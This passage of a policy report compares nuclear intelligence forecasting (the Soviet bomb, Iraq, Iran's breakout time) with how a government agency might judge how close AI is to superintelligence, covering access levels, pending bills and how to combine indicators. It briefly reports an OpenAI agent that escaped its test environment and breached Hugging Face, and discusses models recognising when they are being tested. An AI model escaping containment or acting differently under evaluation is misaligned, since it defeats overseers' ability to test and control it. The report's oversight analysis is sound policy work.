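The analysts knew roughly how short of good ore the Soviets were, but they underestimated how much a determined developer could do without it. Cotra made the same mistake about compute in her biological anchors report, and an agency that relies on training compute could repeat it.

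Deliberate caution didn't make the estimate accurate either. According to a State Department note on the July 1949 version (Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, 1949), the estimates assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners wanted to be safe. The committee had proof of a large programme for heavy-water reactors, but not even a rumour that the Soviets had the graphite for graphite reactors. The plutonium in the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

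In October 1949, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that the agency's estimate for the first Soviet atomic bomb was off by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, a date his July 1948 memo to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, had called only "remotely possible". The committee's chairman read out the CIA's other date, mid-1953, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter could choose the more flattering date because the CIA had never attached a probability to either.

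The United States was much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. On 3 September, five days after the explosion, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the northern Pacific. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes, but officials still took the 112th seriously.

### Iraq, missed and then imagined

In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had such a programme and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. This account comes from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the inquiry into weapons of mass destruction (WMD) that President George W. Bush ordered in 2004.

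During the 1990s the agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon if it restarted the programme. By 1997 they couldn't tell whether it had. International inspections ended in 1998, which gave Iraq more opportunity to work in secret, but at the end of 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards a weapon.

US intelligence agencies changed their assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme after learning in March 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for small rockets. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors rockets that used tubes of the same size and material. But the US Army's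 specialists in conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its conclusion.

The agencies set out their joint view in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002). Most of them believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it got fissile material from abroad. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991, and judged that the tubes were for rockets.

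The commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its history, but objected that the suspicion hardened until almost no evidence could count against it. The CIA treated signs that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, and it attributed the lack of evidence partly to successful concealment. An agency that suspects an AI company of hiding a much stronger internal model could reason the same way.

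The underestimate of 1990 helped cause the overestimate of 2002, because analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991. AISI has repeatedly underestimated the hacking ability of AI systems, and it could overcorrect in the same way if embarrassment over the last surprise led it to accept weaker evidence.

Two departments dissented in writing. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a coherent programme and declined "to project a timeline" for work it did not see happening. The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but still thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme, based on other evidence. The State Department came closest to the truth, although it too believed Iraq was making at least a limited effort.

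The public learned little of this. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the classified estimate had more serious dissents than any other that the United States has declassified. The public version mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes, and did not say that the Energy Department was among them.

Whether political pressure distorted the estimate is still debatable. The commission found no evidence of it, and every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement for political reasons. But the commission was "not authorized to investigate" how policymakers had used the intelligence (quoted in SourceWatch, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the public assessments had been fairly reasonable until 2002 and then changed suddenly, which long-standing bad habits don't explain well. The discovery of the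 tubes explains part of the change. Haste may explain some of the rest, since it can lower the quality of the work without anyone telling analysts what to conclude. The agencies wrote the estimate in three weeks, when such documents normally take months, shortly before Congress voted on war.

### Breakout time and how to calculate it

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Governments can calculate it partly because physics determines roughly how much material a weapon needs, and scientists have known the amount for decades. Inspectors can also measure how much enriched uranium the country already has, count its enrichment machines, and work out how fast those machines produce more. If inspectors keep coming back, they will notice when the uranium stock or the machines change.

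In its simplest form, the calculation is

breakout time = (amount needed − amount in stock) / monthly production

Suppose a weapon needs 100 units of material, and a country has 40 and can make 5 a month. Its breakout time is 60 / 5 = 12 months. With 90 units in stock it would be two months. (A real calculation also allows for how enriched the stock is, since partly enriched uranium needs less further work.)

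Suppose the inspectors leave when the stock is 40 units and return six months later. Just before they return, the country could have between 40 and 70 units, so its breakout time is between 6 and 12 months. If it also has a secret plant as large as the known one, it could have made another 30 units and already have all 100. After six months without access, the estimate has widened from 12 months to anywhere between zero and 12.

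Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers limited its enriched uranium and centrifuges so that producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb would take at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By May 2025, American defence intelligence estimated that this would take "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

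A country with enough material still has to build the weapon, and estimating how long that takes relies far more on judgement. The table combines the research service's figures with ones that anonymous sources gave Reuters. The Miami Herald carried the Reuters story, and another newspaper ran it as *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

| When | Time to enough material | Time to a complete weapon |
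|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 agreement | At least a year | About a year |
| Spring 2022 | As little as a week | About a year |
| Just before the strikes of June 2025 | Probably under a week | Three to six months |
| After the strikes, and still in May 2026 | Unclear | Nine months to a year |

In 2022 an official could truthfully have said that Iran was a week from breakout, and many listeners would have thought it was a week from a bomb.

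Breakout time also measured only what Iran might do at plants the inspectors knew about. The US government long thought Iran would be more likely to use secret ones, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's ability to make a weapon. Negotiators used it because it gave them a number to bargain over and helped them defend the agreement at home. They chose a year to give other countries time to respond, according to a former White House official. There is no public evidence that Iran ever attempted a breakout, so nobody can check the estimates against an outcome.

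Most of the data for this calculation has since become unavailable. In June 2022 Iran removed monitoring equipment belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and said it could never recover that knowledge (IAEA, 2025). In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the inspectors left. According to Scientific American, Iran had about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the time, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

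Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites at the time of the IAEA's November meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant the day before the bombing began, but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

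Political leaders made claims about the damage without waiting for better evidence. The White House declared the sites "obliterated", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported that an early American intelligence assessment found Iran's centrifuges largely intact. The estimates in the table suggest that the strikes delayed a weapon by roughly half a year. American and Israeli agencies also disagreed with each other, partly because they made different assumptions and tolerated different amounts of risk, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

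### How far the comparison holds for AI

| Input to breakout time | For uranium | For superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Known from physics | No agreed amount of anything |
| Amount in stock | Inspectors measure it | Test scores, which cover some abilities |
| Rate of production | Number and type of machines | Trend lines, which may bend if AI speeds up research |
| Notice of changes | Regular inspections | Mostly what companies choose to share |

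An agency cannot calculate a breakout time for superintelligence because, as the first row shows, there is no scale on which to mark the end point. It can do a similar calculation for a narrower milestone. The earlier estimate that a model would reach a one-month time horizon in 10 to 31 months was a breakout time of this kind. Like Iran's breakout time, it gives a precise date for one component, which is easy to mistake for a date for the whole.

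Nuclear analysts also had a completed project to use as a guide. In 1949 they knew that a bomb was possible, what went into it and how long the Americans had taken, yet they misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years. An agency assessing AI systems has no such guide because nobody has built a superintelligence. If one company succeeds, its rivals will have the same advantage the Soviets had in going second, and an agency should expect them to need less time than the first company did.

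An agency could not count on finding out after a company had built a superintelligent system, either. An atomic explosion in the open air spreads radioactive dust across an ocean, but a company could run a superintelligent system in an ordinary data centre without outsiders seeing anything unusual. Uranium is also much easier to track than a model, which a company can copy to another building.

In other ways, an AI agency has an easier job. It can run the model and see what it does, while the CIA had to infer Soviet progress from intercepted letters and shipments of calcium. Most of the leading developers are American companies, and Congress could require them to hand over records, admit inspectors and answer questions under oath. Congress had no such power over the Soviet program, and it has less power over Chinese developers than over American ones. But several Chinese developers publish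 their models' weights, so anyone can test those models.

The lesson about access applies well to AI. Inspectors who returned to Iraq in autumn 2002 reached the right answer about the tubes before the war, while the CIA, working from a distance, did not. But inspectors mostly see what a country has declared. The AI equivalent of a secret plant is an internal model that the agency doesn't know exists, and even very good access to released models won't reveal it.

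Recording dissent could also help an agency assess AI. The dissents on Iraq didn't prevent the error, but they let later investigators see which department had reasoned well about which piece of evidence. An agency could use such a record to decide whom to trust next time. The dissents could also have helped readers of the public version, but the government left them out. The State Department's refusal to give a date is a useful precedent, because an AI agency ordered to report how close superintelligence is may sometimes have to answer that the evidence doesn't support a date.

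Political pressure may be harder to guard against than the others. It has already reached CAISI, where the White House removed a director and officials paused publication, but reporters could at least discover those acts. In Iraq's case, much of the damage came from a rushed deadline and a public summary that left out the main objections, and neither required anyone to order an analyst to change a conclusion.

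## What an agency would need: proposals for powers, access and method

The inspectors who returned to Iraq in 2002 judged the aluminium tubes better than the CIA did, largely because they could investigate on site. An AI agency's access could range from a customer account to staff on the same floor as the people who train the models. Members of Congress and think tanks have proposed several arrangements, which differ most in what the assessor can see.

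### Levels of access

Most outside testing of AI models is black-box testing, in which the assessor sends requests and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too weak for a serious audit. Black-box testers can find failures, but they learn little about the causes and can easily miss problems they didn't think to test for. The paper calls for auditors to also have white-box access to the model's weights and internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data and the developer's own test results.

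For an agency that has to judge closeness to superintelligence, it helps to divide access more finely:

| Access | What the assessor can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test the released product as a customer would | What can this product do, at a minimum? |
| Versions without safety filters | Run the same tests without refusals | What could it do if someone got past the safeguards? |
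| Weights | Train the model further and examine its internal workings | Does it have abilities that ordinary tests miss? |
| Training records | Compare compute, data and scores across training runs | Is a jump coming, and what is causing it? |
| Internal usage data | Count and sample the work that staff give to AI | How much AI research does AI do, and how fast is that share rising? |
| Staff interviews | Ask people what the strongest models fail at | Which abilities are missing, and is there a stronger model? |

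The first three kinds of access help an agency measure what one model can do now. They make a low score more informative, because removing the filters and training the model on the task rules out two common reasons for a misleading failure. Access to the weights also helps researchers deal with evaluation awareness. They can look for internal signals that the model has recognised a test, suppress them, and check whether its behaviour changes.

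Training records, usage data and interviews are more useful than model weights for judging how soon the gap to superintelligence might close. METR needed this kind of evidence to estimate how fast Anthropic was speeding up. An agency with limited bargaining power should probably ask for it first, even though weights sound like the deepest form of access. Companies also fear losing their weights most, so a request for them is likely to cause the longest argument.

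The company writes the records and employs the people being interviewed, so an agency that relied on these sources alone could not tell an honest account from a flattering one. It would still need to run its own tests on the strongest internal model. It would also need the same access at every leading company, since otherwise it would have detailed knowledge only of those that agreed to cooperate.

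### What the bills would provide

Of the bills, Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would provide the most access and most directly address how close systems are to superintelligence. It would let the Energy Department request whatever it needed for testing, including model weights, and would require it to evaluate whether systems might approach superintelligence. The other bills concern the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

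In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, more than six times its recent budget, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The draft would also let the centre hire any number of specialists and pay each of them up to the vice president's salary.

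Under the draft, the centre would license private assessors, called independent verification organisations. Every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10^26 operations would have to hire one. The assessor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the centre every six months. It would have to report again within seven days if a newly discovered capability overturned an earlier finding. Its reports would have to describe any material limit on its access. METR's agreement with Anthropic gave METR the right to disclose such limits, but the draft would make disclosure compulsory.

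Under the draft, one of the centre's duties would be to compare countries' progress "toward key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence", which is close to assessing progress towards superintelligence. However, the assessors, who would have the best access, would judge only whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. The centre would have to infer progress towards the milestones from the assessors' reports, its own tests and whatever information companies volunteered. A short amendment requiring assessors to report on the milestones too would solve much of this problem.

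The *AI Security and Innovation Act*, also from June, is a far smaller bill. It would authorise $20 million a year, less than the $28 million the administration had already requested for the centre. Testing would depend on voluntary agreements, the director could decide whether to publish an evaluation, and the centre could hire only 15 people at the higher pay rates. The bill also includes a milestones duty, again for comparing the United States with its adversaries. It appears to be the Obernolte bill to put the centre into law that the House Science Committee advanced on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

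In July, Obernolte introduced a third bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. The bill keeps the licensed assessors, with access to unredacted records at any time, and adds a power to stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

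The FRONTIER Act would require an assessor only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. This leaves a gap that matters a lot for superintelligence, because a company that sold nothing while it worked on a single very capable model would never need an assessor, however much it spent. The new official in charge could raise these thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* separately criticizes the bill for giving this official a long list of rules to write but creating the post in one line of its definitions section.

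| Proposal | Strongest access | Who assesses | Nearest thing to a duty to judge closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Anything requested, including weights | Energy Department | Evaluate potential to approach superintelligence |
| Great American AI Act draft | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Licensed private assessors | Compare progress towards key milestones |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Whatever companies agree to | The centre | Compare capabilities with adversaries' at key milestones |
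| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, at the largest companies | Licensed private assessors | None, only imminent catastrophic risk |

No single bill combines a clear mandate to assess how close AI is to superintelligence with the access and funding to do it. S. 2938 has the mandate and the access. The Great American AI Act draft has the funding and most of the access, but the question it sets could be more precise. A U.S. Senate (2026) text from July, which would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. This avoids the problems with compute thresholds, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the law covers it.

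### Reporting between inspections

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the centre to have at least 184 staff and $84 million a year, which is about the size of AISI's budget. It thinks the centre's autonomy matters more than its size. It recommends that the centre post staff inside the companies and report directly to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

IFP also lists the figures that companies should share as they go. For judging closeness, the most useful ones are probably:

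- the gap in test scores between a company's internal models and its public ones
- the split of compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and paying customers
- compute spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed
- how often a person reviews or steps into each type of task given to AI

An agency that received these figures from every leading company each quarter could start to estimate whether better AI is speeding up research faster than research is getting harder. But IFP doesn't recommend making companies disclose them. It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. That limit seems too cautious for an agency with a statutory duty to judge how close AI is to superintelligence, because a company could stop sending voluntary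 figures as soon as they became alarming.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill on IFP's list, would make a small part of this compulsory. It would require reports about internal models that "when unprompted" have shown they can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, this excludes a model that automates research because its developer's staff told it to, which is how such automation is most likely to happen.

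One trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest for reassessing plans is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. To apply it, an agency would need a rule for counting research. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in September, so if the agency counts workdays, AI already did about three-quarters of the work there, which meets the threshold. If it counts research tasks that an agent can finish unaided, OpenAI's figure of 46% for tasks of two to four hours falls just short, and the figure for longer tasks is presumably lower. If the agency chose the rule after seeing the data, it could get whichever answer it wanted.

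### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce all of these. None appears to have had a floor vote since the election.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed AI rules but will need to get them past President Trump's veto. He thinks this favours a light-touch law that addresses the core concerns. As a prediction, this is reasonable, because a bill needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override a veto.

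Seven of the 26 founding members of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on 19 November, are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The founders cited the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. A caucus can arrange briefings and draft bills, but it can't force a company to hand over anything.

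Of the proposals above, the voluntary $20 million bill looks easiest to pass in this situation and S. 2938 hardest. The proposals that look easier to pass would generally be less useful for judging how close an AI system is to superintelligence.

### Objections to a stronger agency

Cost is the weakest objection, because $100 million is very little compared with what the AI companies spend, though it is a lot for a small office in the Commerce Department. It would pay for about as much AI use as 170 median OpenAI researchers account for in a year. A stronger version of the objection is that the money wouldn't attract the right people, since even a salary equal to the vice president's is well below what a leading company pays.

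Delay is more serious, but most of the proposals limit it by letting assessments run alongside development. Under the FRONTIER Act, only an emergency order would stop work, and a provisional order would lapse after 45 days. So the delay would come mainly from false alarms.

Companies also worry about leaks. Every additional person who sees a training method could sell it, leak it by accident or take it to their next job. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the industry-level figures well, so publishing them would change little. It makes an exception for real breakthroughs. Anthropic evidently would withhold more than IFP would, since it redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

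They may both be right, because a general figure for how fast training is getting more efficient reveals much less than the training recipe. The agency could see the recipe on the company's premises and publish only the figure. The model's weights needn't leave the premises either. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis they want on a model through the developer's systems, without being able to copy it.

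Capture is harder to deal with. In both bills with licensed assessors, the developer chooses and hires its own. An assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as auditors and credit-rating agencies have shown in finance. The Great American AI Act draft would require licensed assessors to be independent of the industry, and the centre would revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. The threat of losing a licence is a strong incentive in ordinary cases but not much use if the mistake concerns superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act would add a yearly review of the assessors' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It would be simpler for the agency to charge the companies a fee and assign the assessors itself. The June draft already lets the centre charge such fees.

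Government staff working inside a company can also gradually adopt its point of view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long they stay at one site. An AI agency could do the same, though it might struggle to find enough qualified people to rotate.

People on opposite political sides object to the power such an agency would give the state. An agency that knows what every internal model can do, and can shut one down, gives the president a way to punish a company he dislikes or to take its capabilities for the government. S. 2938 calls for plans for possible nationalisation. IFP lists avoiding "a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused" among its criteria for any policy.

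The FRONTIER Act has the most developed proposal. A final order from the commerce secretary would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the company could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. This process would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company might well prefer it to the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly got in June.

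But none of that protects the assessment itself. IFP's proposed direct line to a senior official would increase the centre's influence, though after the events of 2026 it seems unlikely to protect the centre's independence. The draft Great American AI Act would let the director send assessments directly to two White House bodies, including the office Kratsios runs. Requiring the director to send the same document to Congress on the same day would make it much harder for the White House to change or suppress it.

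### Combining indicators that can all be wrong

With better access, an agency would have several indicators, each unreliable in its own way. Sarma and colleagues think that combining imperfect signals is more useful than looking for one definitive measure. Combining them would help an agency less if they tend to be wrong at the same time.

Suppose the agency starts with a 10% probability that some AI system will outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks within two years. An indicator, such as a sharp rise in test scores, would appear in 80% of cases where this forecast is true and in 10% of cases where it is false. Out of 1,000 cases, the forecast would be true in 100 and false in 900. The indicator would appear in 80 of the true cases and 90 of the false ones, so its appearance would raise the probability from 10% to 80 out of 170, or 47%.

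The result is under a half, much lower than many people would guess. This is because false cases are nine times as common as true ones to begin with, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

If a second indicator of the same quality had errors unrelated to the first one's, it would appear in 64 of the 80 true cases and 9 of the 90 false ones. Of those 73 cases, 64 (88%) would be true.

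If the two indicators share a flaw, the second adds much less. A simple way to model this is to assume that the second indicator just repeats the first in some fraction of cases and is independent in the rest:

| How often the second indicator just repeats the first | Probability after both appear |
|---|---|
| Never | 88% |
| 25% of the time | 70% |
| 50% of the time | 59% |
| 75% of the time | 52% |
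| Always | 47% |

Even a modest overlap between sources of evidence removes much of the benefit of combining them. METR's time horizons and the ECI probably overlap quite a bit, since both depend heavily on tasks that are easy to score. An expert panel that has read METR's charts overlaps with them too. A company's plans for allocating chips, or a random sample of research tasks given to agents, would be more independent, but an agency needs inside access to get either. Inside access is therefore valuable partly because it provides evidence with different flaws.

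The absence of an indicator is also evidence, but it should give an agency with poor access little reassurance. If the first indicator doesn't appear, the probability falls from 10% to 2.4%. But suppose the agency can see only released models, so that the indicator would appear in just 30% of true cases. Its absence then lowers the probability only to 8%.

The 80% and the 10% are hard to justify, because nobody has observed a single case of superintelligence arriving. If the false-alarm rate is 20% rather than 10%, the first indicator raises the probability to 31% instead of 47%. The prior matters at least as much. With a prior of 2%, both indicators together raise the probability to only 57%, but with a prior of 30% they raise it to 96%.

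An agency can estimate the rates from smaller events. It could check how often a jump in training efficiency came before a model passed the next threshold on its list, and how often nothing followed. After a few years it would have maybe a dozen cases, and the rates might not carry over to superintelligence. I still expect this to be worth doing, mostly because people who disagree about the conclusion would have to find out which of three or four numbers they disagree about.

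### What a credible report would contain

The agency would publish its thresholds, and the rule for counting each as passed, before it collected any evidence. Each edition would then have an entry for every threshold. An invented one might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Complete a specified year-long research project unaided, to a standard that leading scientists can't beat |
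| Status | No tested system has passed |
| Forecast | 25% by the end of 2028, with individual assessors between 8% and 60% |
| Main evidence | Usage data from four companies, tests of three internal models |
| Access gaps | Company D gave no training records, and Company E did not confirm whether it has a stronger internal model |
| Dissent | Two of nine assessors gave at least 50%, because they think usage data understate recent progress |
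| Past record | 14 of the last 20 forecasts scored better than a simple trend line |

Anyone who disputes the 25% can see what to challenge. A company that thinks the figure is too high can offer its training records, and a critic who thinks it is too low can ask why the agency accepted Company E's silence. The range matters because governments may act at different thresholds, such as 20% or 50%, and each needs to know how many assessors' estimates are above its own.

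The agency could also leave a forecast blank and explain why, as the State Department's analysts did on Iraq. Readers shouldn't treat a blank as a low forecast, since it might only mean that the agency didn't have access to the strongest models at two of the five leading companies.

Some evidence would have to stay classified, such as details of an attack that a model discovered or a company's training methods. The public version could leave those out and still give the same probabilities, access gaps and dissents as the classified one. The Great American AI Act draft would require companies that redact their safety reports to describe what kind of material they removed, justify the removal, and keep the original for five years. This is a good rule that an agency could also follow, with the Government Accountability Office comparing the public and classified versions.

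Both June bills would make this difficult. Information that a company gives the centre could not become public without the company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate that company's activity. The drafters presumably wanted to encourage companies to share, but read strictly, the bills might stop the agency from publishing a forecast that revealed what it had learned inside companies, or stop a regulator from acting on it. To report credibly, the agency would need an exception for probabilities, gaps in its access and its own conclusions.

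### Could it arrive in time?

The legal timetables are slow. Under the Great American AI Act draft, companies would have a year from enactment to hire their first licensed assessor. If a similar bill became law in July 2027, the first assessments would be due by July 2028. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They may be wrong, but a system for warning about superintelligence shouldn't depend on their being wrong.

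Even an established agency would have to work quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between yearly reports and threefold between six-monthly ones. METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks, long enough for horizons to grow by about 60%. Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking AI more like the way financial firms track markets.

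This probably means a quarterly report, based on figures that companies send automatically, and a short notice within days when a system passes a threshold. The seven-day and 72-hour deadlines in the two Obernolte bills would work for the notices. The government would also need to decide beforehand what each threshold triggers, because Congress is unlikely to legislate in the weeks between a notice and the next model.

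In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) is more pessimistic about timing and thinks governments may pass a point of no return without recognising it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which a government can find and monitor, but running the finished model can take only a few. The weights of the best open models fit in about a terabyte, so once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. On this view, an agency that reaches a correct verdict only after training has missed the easiest chance to act.

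Barnett therefore recommends acting conservatively while the evidence is unclear, which means accepting more false alarms. Even if a government rejects that advice, his point about training affects how the agency should be designed. An agency that examines models shortly before release does so too late. It would do better to publish a forecast before each very large training run and update it as results come in. For this it would need training records and advance notice of runs, which it could not get by testing finished models.

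CAISSI could begin some of this without a new law. It could publish a list of thresholds, ask the leading companies for quarterly figures, and name those that declined. A first edition by mid-2027 seems feasible if the White House allowed it, which is far from certain given what happened to the centre's publications in June. There would probably be many gaps in access, and CAISSI would have no power to fill them.
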